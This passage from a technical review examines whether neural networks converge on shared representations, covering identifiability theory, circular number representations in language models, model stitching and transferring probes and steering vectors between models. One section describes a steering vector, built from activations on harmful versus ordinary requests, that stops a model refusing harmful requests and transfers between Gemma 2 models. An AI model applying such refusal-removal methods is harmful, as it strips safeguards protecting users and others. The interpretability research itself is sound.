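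The derivation assumes that both networks' inputs vary along the same directions and that training starts from small weights, but simulations matched the formula. Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on non-overlapping sets of CIFAR-10 photographs. The copies were less similar in which images they placed close together when more of the labels were random, and this similarity dipped near the interpolation threshold.

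They also found that networks with equal test error can differ in how well their representations agree. In the simple networks, once there was more than enough data to pass the threshold, test error was nearly the same at every noise level, but agreement was higher when the noise was lower. Performance is therefore an imperfect guide to convergence, contrary to a simple reading of the platonic hypothesis.

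The language models that Zhou and colleagues tested showed no dip as the corpus grew. The study covered only four corpus sizes, so it could have missed a narrow dip. The models trained on the two larger corpora also had about three times as many parameters as the others.

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* makes a more general argument from sample size. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all settings of its parameters and updates it as data arrive. With enough data, nearly all the probability falls on the settings that best approximate the process that generated them. Two models flexible enough to represent that process must therefore learn the same function, and the paper concludes from this that their representations align.

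A second result, the "disunion theorem", covers models that differ in what they can approximate, such as a limited model and a flexible one. These models learn distinct representations, and the separation between them grows exponentially with the amount of data.

The weak point of the argument is the step from learning the same function to having the same representation. Two networks can give identical outputs for every possible input and still differ in how far apart their internal representations of those inputs are.

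### Stretching a representation without changing the output

Suppose a network represents drinks with two coordinates, and its output layer calculates two scores. The "winter" score is the sum of the coordinates, and the "dessert" score is the second coordinate alone. A second network triples the first coordinate but gives it a third of the weight in the winter score.

| Drink | First network | Second network | Winter score in both | Dessert score in both |
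|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Cocoa | (2, 3) | (6, 3) | 5 | 3 |
| Iced tea | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, tea is 2 units from iced tea and 3 from cocoa. In the second, it is 6 units from iced tea and still 3 from cocoa, so its nearest neighbour has changed. Yet both networks produce the same scores for every drink. No additional data could favour one network over the other, because both would make the same errors on it.

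The same thing works for any invertible linear map V. If h is the representation and W the output layer, then

Wh = (WV⁻¹)(Vh)

so the output layer can compensate for V. Unless V is a rotation or reflection, it changes some distances, so the geometry of a trained network depends on how training chooses V.

### How the starting weights can fix the stretch

Shi and colleagues answered this question for a linear autoencoder, which encodes its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. For example, with a single coordinate, the encoder multiplies the input by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w, so perfect reconstruction requires only that ew = 1. Both e = 1, w = 1 and e = 2, w = 0.5 satisfy this.

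Let g be the slope of the training loss with respect to the product ew. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent changes e at the rate −gw and w at the rate −ge. Both e² and w² then change at the rate −2gew, so the difference between them,

c = e² − w²

never changes. Combining this with ew = 1 gives the final encoder weight:

e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

If training starts from e = 2 and w = 1, c is 3 and the encoder weight ends at 1.82. If it starts from e = 1 and w = 2, c is −3 and the encoder weight ends at 0.55. An autoencoder with two coordinates, the first starting from the first pair of weights and the second from the other, will stretch the first coordinate 3.3 times as much as the second. A run with the starting weights exchanged will stretch the second coordinate 3.3 times as much as the first. The data affect g but not c, so they don't affect the stretch.

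With more coordinates, c becomes a matrix, and Shi and colleagues proved the corresponding result. Two runs with independent random starting weights will almost surely have a CKA below 1, and the limit on how similar they are likely to be does not depend on the training examples. The assumption that Karkada and colleagues made about word2vec also relies on the conservation of c, which keeps word2vec's two tables balanced if they start balanced.

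Weight decay removes this freedom. It adds a penalty proportional to e² + w², which, among weights with the same product, is smallest when e and w are equal. Every run therefore ends with the same stretch, and only rotations and reflections remain free. Using a single matrix for encoding and decoding has the same effect. Starting from very small weights has nearly the same effect, because c is then close to zero.

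The experiments agreed with the theory. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 at any finite sample size, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a shared matrix or small starting weights, runs reliably agreed once they had about 4,000 examples. Even without any of these, the runs came to agree on the subspace the data occupied. Shi and colleagues suggest that a similar freedom could make sparse autoencoders with different random seeds learn different individual features but the same subspaces.

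The effect was less severe in image classifiers with a linear output layer. Leftover imbalance between the layers made the distances in two runs differ more than their outputs did, and weight decay removed this excess. But with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on nearest neighbours even without weight decay, which the researchers had not expected. Developers commonly use weight decay to train language models, so the stretch may be more constrained there too, though no theorem establishes this for such large, nonlinear networks.

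### Objectives that turn the same statistics into different distances

Even when training leaves no freedom to stretch, the geometry can depend on the objective. The platonic argument used a contrastive learner whose inner products approach the PMI. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive objectives. Under InfoNCE, inner products follow the PMI, while under the spectral contrastive loss they follow the co-occurrence ratio itself, without the logarithm. For dawn and birdsong, which occurred together three times as often as chance predicts, the target inner product is log 3 ≈ 1.10 under InfoNCE and 3 under the spectral loss.

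In an idealized model with finitely many inputs, the two geometries are related by a simple formula. After scaling all vectors to length 1, let D be the squared distance between two inputs for the InfoNCE learner. For the spectral learner, the squared distance approaches

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is the temperature, a setting that controls how sharply the probability of two inputs occurring together falls with distance. With t = 0.5, the distances compare as follows.

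| Squared distance, InfoNCE | Squared distance, spectral loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.96 |

Both columns put the distances in the same order, so with enough data the learners agree on every neighbour and on the ranking of all distances. But the largest squared distance in the table is eight times the smallest for one learner and 2.5 times for the other. More data doesn't remove this difference, because it brings each learner closer to its own limit. Two learners with the same objective approach the same distances.

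Learners needed a lot of data to agree on the order of the distances, even with only eight inputs. None of 96 pairs of learners ranked all the distances identically with up to 268 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. A less exact match would need far fewer examples.

The pattern did not hold in image networks trained with the two objectives. With 500,000 images, even the nearest neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. After allowing for a straight-line relationship between the distances, Shi and colleagues found that an order-preserving curve removed only about 15 per cent of the remaining discrepancy, whereas the theory predicts 100 per cent. Real networks trained with different objectives therefore differ in more ways than the theorem describes. The theorem still shows that the data alone cannot determine the distances, because the two ideal learners had the same data and differed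 only in their objective.

### What identical predictions imply

Identifiability results limit this freedom. They concern what we can infer about two models' representations if the models make the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues proved an influential version in 2021, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives a unified proof.

The result covers models that score each possible output y by the inner product of the input's representation f(x) with a vector g(y), and turn the scores into probabilities. The last step of a typical language model has this form. For any two outputs y and y₀,

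f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)]

If a second model assigns the same probabilities, its inner products must equal those of the first. When the representations have d coordinates, choosing d outputs besides y₀ gives d equations for the coordinates of f(x). As long as the difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, solving these equations gives f(x) = A f′(x), where A is the same invertible matrix for every input.

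So two such models can differ only by a linear map. If we know only their predictions, that map can include stretches like the one in the drinks example, as well as rotations and reflections. This supports a weaker version of the data account, in which enough data fix the representation up to a linear map. A linear probe refitted for the second model would then work exactly as well as it did on the first.

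The theorem applies only to the representation that feeds the output layer, and both models must have the same number of coordinates. It also requires identical probabilities, which trained models never have. Models with slightly different predictions can have very different representations, because the equations involve logarithms of the probabilities. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the average prediction loss changes by less than 0.00001, but the logarithm changes by 6.9, and the inner products have to differ accordingly.

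Some objectives leave representations less freedom to vary between training runs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) calls representations near-identifiable if separate training runs produce the same ones up to a simple class of maps. It cites a proof that InfoNCE determines representations up to rotations, reflections and shifts, all of which preserve distances. The proof requires that the altered copies of each input used in training spread out equally in all directions of the underlying space. That is a strong condition, but where it holds, the objective determines the distances that a linear output layer leaves undetermined.

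### Do networks share directions in their weights?

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in the weights themselves. They collected more than 1,200 models, grouped them by architecture, and applied principal component analysis to each layer's weights. In 500 Mistral 7B models adapted to different tasks, 16 or fewer directions captured most of the variation in each layer's adaptations.

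They tested whether these directions were sufficient by using them to rebuild the weights of models left out of the original analysis. When they restricted the weights of five vision transformers to just 16 shared directions, accuracy fell only from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent.

If the hypothesis is right, the shared directions depend more on architecture than on data, since they appeared across unrelated datasets. But it can't explain why models with different architectures converge, because Kaushik and colleagues had no way to compare subspaces across architectures. The hypothesis is also about weights, and networks with different weights can have identical representational geometries.

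Many of the models, including all 500 Mistral adaptations, also started from the same pretrained network. They therefore inherited a common coordinate system, and the directions they share may be weak evidence about networks that start from different random weights. There is less evidence from networks trained from scratch. For nine such image classifiers, rebuilding the weights of models left out of the analysis lowered average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.9 per cent.

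The mathematical analysis has similar limits. It assumes that the ideal solutions to all tasks belong to one space of functions and have bounded size, and that each trained model comes close to its ideal solution. It also assumes an eigengap, meaning that the last shared direction included is clearly stronger than the first one left out. Under these assumptions, analysing enough models recovers the strongest directions that the ideal solutions share. To extend this result to weights, the researchers also assume that all the models start from the same pretrained weights and stay close enough to them for a linear approximation to hold. They state that the analysis does not prove universality, because a small set of directions need not capture most of the variation.

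### Which part of training fixes what

Results for simple models suggest that the data determine some properties of representations and developers' choices determine others. The entries below hold exactly only under the theorems' assumptions, and experiments on larger networks have only partly confirmed them.

| Source | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The co-occurrence statistics that models approximate, more accurately with more examples and less noise | How those statistics become distances |
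| Objective | Whether inner products follow PMI or another function of the statistics; for InfoNCE under suitable conditions, all distances | With a linear output layer, any invertible linear map of the representation |
| Regularization or initialization | How far a linear autoencoder stretches each direction: the same in every run with weight decay, dependent on the starting weights without it | Rotation and reflection |

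## Whether a shared shape means a shared computation

Two models can produce the same outputs from representations with different geometries. They can also share a geometry but compute with it differently, or not use it at all. This matters for the last step of the data account, that findings about one model hold for others, because many such findings concern what a model does with its representations.

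A plot or a probe can show that the months lie on a circle in two models, but researchers have to intervene to show that either model uses the circle. They can move August's activation to October's position on the circle without changing the prompt, then check whether the model answers as if the prompt had said October. To show that both models use the circle in the same way, they have to make matching changes at each step of the calculation in both and get matching effects. Moving August's activation isn't enough, because it could work equally well in both models even if one rotates around the circle and the other looks up memorized answers.

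### Moving a weekday around its circle

Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions such as which day is two days from Monday. At the weekday's token, they replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions, so only the circle carried information about the day. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle and found the answer depended on the angle.

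GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 arithmetic questions about weekdays and 10 of 144 about months, close to the 7 and 12 expected from random guessing. A model can therefore have the circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

The interventions are good evidence that later layers use the circle to identify which day the question mentions. They don't show how those layers add two days to it, because any procedure that can tell the seven points on the circle apart would respond to the interventions.

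Gupta and colleagues tested whether the positions between days on a model's weekday ring have any meaning. They moved an activation around the ring at constant speed in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The outputs of Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL also changed less near the days than between them.

They then gave Llama prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved Wednesday's activation towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour hardly changed. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one or two hours. Llama apparently uses the ring to identify the day but not the time of day, even though times of day slightly shift a weekday's position on it.

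### Adding numbers with a helix

The evidence that several models use the same shape is stronger for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine functions: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine wave for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they called the shape a generalized helix.

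To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a model on one sum, such as 25 + 14, and then on another, such as 61 + 14. During the second run, they replaced the activation at 61 with the helix's value for 25 and measured how much the model's score for the answer 39 rose. The table compares the results in GPT-J for the helix, the real activation for 25, and a version of that activation reduced to its largest principal components.

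| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

For addition, the helix has 86 per cent of the effect of the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. For multiplication and division, the helix does worse than the principal components, which suggests that GPT-J also uses information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

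Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention copies the two helices to the last token. There, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 (the parts of those layers that process one token at a time) build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this the Clock algorithm, because adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles, as on a clock face. But they could not isolate the step that adds the angles.

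In all three models, a helix for the sum also fitted the activation at the last token and affected the answer, but less so in Llama, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently. The models therefore use a similar shape for addition, but it is less certain that they use it in the same way. Models that split numbers into single digits must need additional steps.

### Two ways to add on one circle

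Small networks trained on a single task are easier to analyze. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually arranged the numbers on circles but seemed to add them in two different ways.

Let θ_a and θ_b be the angles of the two numbers on a circle. The clock method computes the position of their sum with identities such as

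cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

which requires multiplying the two inputs. The pizza method averages the two points instead. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the midpoint as

cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the angle of the sum, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. This works on a 12-hour clock, for example, where each hour is 30 degrees.

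| Pair | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30° | 1 |
| 8 and 5 | 195° | 0.71 | 390° = 30° | 1 |
| 10 and 4 | undefined | 0 | undefined | none |

The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle and gives less certain answers for pairs that are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found that performance depended on the distance between the two numbers in this way in networks with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, but not in a standard transformer. For a single isolated circle in a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network used several circles with different spacings, which compensated for the pairs that any one circle handled poorly.

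The same network had six circles in its embeddings, but some of them contributed little to how it added. Three were enough for 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the weaker circles helped early in training and remained after the network stopped using them.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that there are two algorithms. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. One group of neurons, for example, responds similarly to numbers about four apart, and several groups with different spacings together identify the answer.

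In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in hundreds of trained networks, and in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both clock and pizza networks, these inputs formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

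They did find a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), in networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. The torus keeps the two angles separate. The disc is a projection of the torus, so they regard both as versions of one scheme.

Whether two networks run the same algorithm thus depends partly on how detailed the description is. Either way, we can't infer the computation from the shape alone, because both methods start from the same circle and give correct answers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues needed information about the neurons to argue that the networks were alike, and they studied only modular addition.

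### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* tests whether the shape of a representation reveals the computation in a large language model. To work out which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle and could move six places around it instead.

The researchers first located where the model does the addition. At the last token of the question, they looked for a small subspace of the activation that carries the starting month. Copying the right subspace from a question about October into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Such swaps worked more than 95 per cent of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping a subspace that carries the answer worked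 instead. The MLP had evidently combined the two inputs, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

They then swapped activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Inserting the activation from "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer February. Inserting the activation from "six months after August" into a sum made the model answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Swaps from months to sums gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time.

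Sums that differ by twelve provide the clearest evidence. The totals 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but their activations produced different numbers when inserted into an addition problem. A model that had only moved around a twelve-month circle would have lost the difference. The swaps also help explain the model's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month for a question such as twenty months after October (10 + 20 = 30), inserting its activation into a sum still produced the correct total in 63 per cent of attempts. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

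Llama does use circles for the addition, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. Probes fitted to these periodic signals on ordinary sums could also steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, although the researchers had to strengthen the signals tenfold. In the layer's MLP, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the total, make most of the MLP's contribution to the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others cut it only to 86 per cent.

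The month circle is present at the month's own token, where Engels and colleagues made their changes, and a circle for the answer appears at the last token in late layers. The circle can therefore still represent the input and the answer while the model adds using decimal waves. This also reconciles the two studies, because moving August to October's position would change the answer however the model adds. The researchers did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February.

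The study covered only one model and only questions that count forward, so Mistral 7B might still rotate its month circle. The results for GPT-J and Llama are similar in that both combine decimal waves in their middle layers. But neither study traced the calculation through individual neurons in both models, which a full test of shared computation would require.

### Similar representations without successful reasoning

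*Convergence Without Understanding* tests whether models that represent problems similarly also reason about them similarly. It compares 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense, then adds two larger models and repeats the comparison by difficulty. For each model, it identifies the first layer at which a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. The average centered kernel alignment (CKA) between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

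The paper concludes that different models encode a problem in similar ways but solve it differently. The drop is weak evidence for this, because late layers also prepare the next token, and two models could reason alike but word their answers differently. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since a separate analysis in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The two sets were similar in size, so the effect of sample size on CKA can't explain the gap. The pattern was clear in science and common misconceptions, negligible in common sense, and reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. The paper suggests that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so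 models that succeed must work alike. This explanation would fit the evidence from number helices, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

Removing the directions that best predicted whether a model would be correct changed only 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. The information was present but had little effect on the answers. The rest of the shared representation may still affect them, since a signal that a problem is easy need not contain its answer.

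### What untrained networks show

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, networks with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained models (0.612). Width alone could raise CKA, but the overlap in each problem's five nearest neighbours was also higher for random networks (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). With 800 problems, unrelated representations would overlap by only about 0.006, so the random networks do share a geometry.

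They probably get much of it from the input. Suppose a network multiplies its input vectors by a matrix R with m rows, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For any two inputs x and y, the average value of the new inner product is

(Rx) · (Ry) = x · y

and with many rows the actual value is close to this average. Two such networks would both nearly reproduce the Gram matrix of their inputs, and so would agree with each other. A random transformer is more complicated, but prompts that share words and format should still tend to get similar activations.

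A raw CKA of 0.8 or 0.9 between trained models means little unless researchers compare it with the score for untrained versions of the same networks.

The paper's comparison of random and trained networks does not establish its claim that the agreement left after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics rather than a common model of reality. Random networks might agree because they group prompts by wording, while trained networks agree, less closely, because they group them by meaning. The score would then fall after training even though the models had learned something in common. Subtracting one score from the other can't separate these sources of agreement.

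A more direct test would compare trained models with untrained ones. If architecture explains the agreement between two trained models, each should resemble an untrained network about as much as it resembles the other trained model. The score of 0.612 for trained models also needs explaining, because the same models scored 0.83 to 0.90 in the comparison by difficulty. The averages may cover different layers, in which case the gap between random and trained networks could depend on which layers are averaged.

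### The same behaviour from unlike internals

Models can also behave identically while working differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project that evolved pictures through open-ended search. Kumar and colleagues trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

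Pictures of each neuron's activity also differed radically between the two networks. The evolved network came close to having one component for each regularity in the image. The trained network had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. It split a single regularity among several unconnected parts and mixed features that should be independent. When they varied individual weights, the picture changed one meaningful feature at a time much more reliably in networks like the evolved one.

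Since the two networks produce the same picture, the difference must come from how they developed. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have fractured representations too, but a network that learns one picture is weak evidence for that. A language model has to handle a huge variety of text, which may favour reusable components.

Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small fitted map. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that it can succeed even when the two networks represent very different information. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. A network that had learned only colours and one that had learned only shapes could both classify these images, and stitching the first to the second worked at every layer they tried.

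Smith and colleagues then fed plain coloured images, with no digits, to the colour network and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy, although its early layers had no information about digit shape. Even ten clusters of random noise worked in place of the first network's activations. The fitted map only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers already associate with one of the ten labels.

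*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces such problems to fitting the map for task accuracy. This can give the later layers activations very different from those they normally receive, and can even make a layer appear more similar to other layers than to itself. The paper recommends fitting the map to reproduce the second network's activations instead. According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the problems arise because ordinary stitching ignores which changes to the input leave each network's representation unchanged. For example, a network that classifies by shape should respond similarly to a red 7 and a green 7, but one that classifies by colour should not.

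There may still be reasons for networks that compute the same function to develop similar representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can share a function without sharing representations, and the reverse. But they also found that the representations can vary much less if the networks' outputs must withstand small random changes to the weights.

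The autoencoder with a single encoder weight e and a single decoder weight w, which reconstructs its input perfectly whenever ew = 1, illustrates why. If both weights receive small independent errors with variance σ², the output for an input of 1 has an error variance of about

σ²(e² + w²)

With e = w = 1, this is 2σ². With e = 2 and w = 0.5, it is 4.25σ², although both networks make no errors without noise. Robustness to noise therefore favours the balanced weights, just as weight decay does. If training puts similar pressure on larger networks, those that compute the same function should have more similar representations than the function alone requires. Even then, researchers could not infer the function from the representation.

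## Carrying interpretability results from one model to another

Finding the direction that represents a concept, or tracing how a model adds two numbers, takes a lot of work and requires access to the model's activations. By the time the results appear, the model may be out of date. If step 5 of the data account is right and findings about one model hold for others, researchers could study a small or open model and apply the results to a larger, newer or closed one.

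Carrying a result from one model to another would save more work for some kinds of result than for others. One common kind is a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards a concept.

| Result | What the two models must share | What the transfer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative finding, such as "months lie on a circle" | The same shape | Nothing, but checking it takes activations from the new model |
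| Probe or steering vector | Geometries that a known map connects | Activations from both models, usually on the same texts |
| Feature dictionary | The same individual directions, once mapped | A map, and a way to check that the entries match |
| Circuit | The same computation | Interventions on matching parts of both models |

Companies that sell access to a closed model rarely reveal its activations, so outsiders can't fit a map from another model to it. They can guess that it arranges the months in a circle, but they can't check. The company could still use all four kinds of result.

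### Two rules for moving a direction

Suppose researchers run the same texts through models A and B, and fit a linear map M that predicts B's activations from A's. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so a vector δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B. A probe reads activations, so it needs a map in the opposite direction. To apply A's probe w to an activation h from model B, researchers first use a second map, N, to carry h back into A's coordinates. The score is then

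w · (Nh) = (Nᵀw) · h

so the probe to use in model B is Nᵀw.

In the seasons example, model C was model A with the first coordinate tripled, so M multiplies that coordinate by three and N divides it by three. In model A, adding (−1, 1) moves spring from (1, 0) to summer at (0, 1). M turns this vector into (−3, 1), which moves C's spring from (3, 0) to C's summer at (0, 1). The rule for probes would instead give (−0.33, 1), which moves spring only to (2.67, 1), far from summer. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation.

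### Number probes

Štefánik and colleagues tested how well a number probe fitted to some layers of a model works on others. The probe models number representations as combinations of sine waves and learns each wave's frequency, phase and amplitude. They fitted it to activations from real text, such as recipes and medical codes, and tested it on numbers left out of the fit. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe fitted to one layer worked well on most other layers, but not on the first or last. When they fitted probes to all layers but one, accuracy on the remaining layer was close to 100 per cent for the intermediate layers of six models from three families.

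Much of this consistency comes from residual connections, which keep the coordinates similar from layer to layer. Two separately trained models have no such connection between them. Štefánik and colleagues fitted new probes for each model and never applied one model's probe to another.

The researchers did carry over the probe's design. Numbers form waves in many models, so they knew what kind of probe to build for each new one. The same design also worked for weekdays and months with very few examples. They fitted the probe to all but one of the weekdays or months, then tested it on the one left out. In each of the six models, it identified 6 of 7 weekdays and 11 of 12 months. It always failed on the first item in the list, even when the researchers reversed the order, so the fault probably lies in the probe.

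A probe can also fail to transfer from one kind of text to another within a single model. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to bare arithmetic expressions did badly on natural text, while probes fitted to natural text worked on both.

### Probes and steering vectors within a family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty if one failed to undo the other. They tested the maps by using them to stitch the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other. The table shows the error in predicting the next token of web text.

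| Smaller and larger model | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The GPT-2 hybrid did about as well as GPT-2 small alone, so the larger model's later layers brought no clear improvement. The other two hybrids did worse than the smaller model alone, so their maps lost information that the later layers depend on.

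Probes transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained probes for eight classification tasks on Pythia 70M, mapped Pythia 160M's activations into the smaller model's coordinates, and applied the probes unchanged. On average, they were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

The researchers also moved steering vectors between the two Gemma models. These vectors make a model answer in another European language. For some languages, they worked almost as well as the receiving model's own vectors, but for others they hardly worked. Vectors for common languages tended to transfer better, much as models agree more about common words than about rare ones.

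In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus a constant should approximately convert one model's activations into the other's. They reason that each model keeps a different projection of one universal set of features.

The researchers tested the hypothesis on the same two sizes of Gemma 2, using a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. The vector comes from the difference between a model's average activations on 128 ordinary requests and on 128 harmful ones. A vector transferred from one model to the other had about the same effect as the receiving model's own vector, though the researchers averaged over only 15 responses at each steering strength. Transferred and native vectors also had similar effects on most of a set of multiple-choice tasks.

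According to Bello and colleagues, a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) found mixed or negative results for linear maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear map. Oozeer and colleagues also fitted their maps to the same data that produced the steering vectors. Success under those conditions is weaker evidence of a general correspondence, because the map may capture only what the task needed.

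### Probes and steering vectors between families

Models from different families are a harder test because they usually have different tokenizers and training data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts without concept labels. They then used these maps to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness (whether an answer is true) and sentiment (whether a review is positive).

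Two concepts and six ordered pairs of models gave 12 comparisons. The moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The moved steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive under criteria set in advance, so the researchers describe the difference as a tendency. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss.

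Keeping 85 per cent may not be enough for a safety monitor. The models' own probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one about 97 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. A moved probe that keeps 85 per cent of the advantage over chance does so

0.5 + 0.85 × 0.47 = 0.90

of the time, so the rate of wrong rankings rises from 3 to 10 per cent.

A good probe for a concept can be a poor steering vector, and even a perfect map between models would not change that. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions within each model, holding the side effects on unrelated text constant. Steering with the direction that best detected truthfulness changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference between its average activations for true and false answers.

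For each ordinary word it tested, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. It fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to map the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. It repeated this for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

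Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The study therefore compared how the rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector affected 2,499 other words. The rank correlation between their effects was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones, close to the 0.85 and 0.78 reached with an unrestricted linear map. A rotation fitted to shuffled words showed no positive correlation.

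The models agree on much more than word co-occurrence statistics can explain. In late layers, the average CKA between models was 0.78, and it was still 0.72 after the study removed what a corpus's PMI values and GloVe word vectors could predict. Longer patterns in the text could explain the rest, so this doesn't refute the data account.

The study also explains why angles are meaningful in these models. The models rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer. Because of this rescaling, later weights generally can't exactly undo a stretch of the activations along one direction, although they could in a network without it. Rotations and changes of overall size remain harmless. This fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles.

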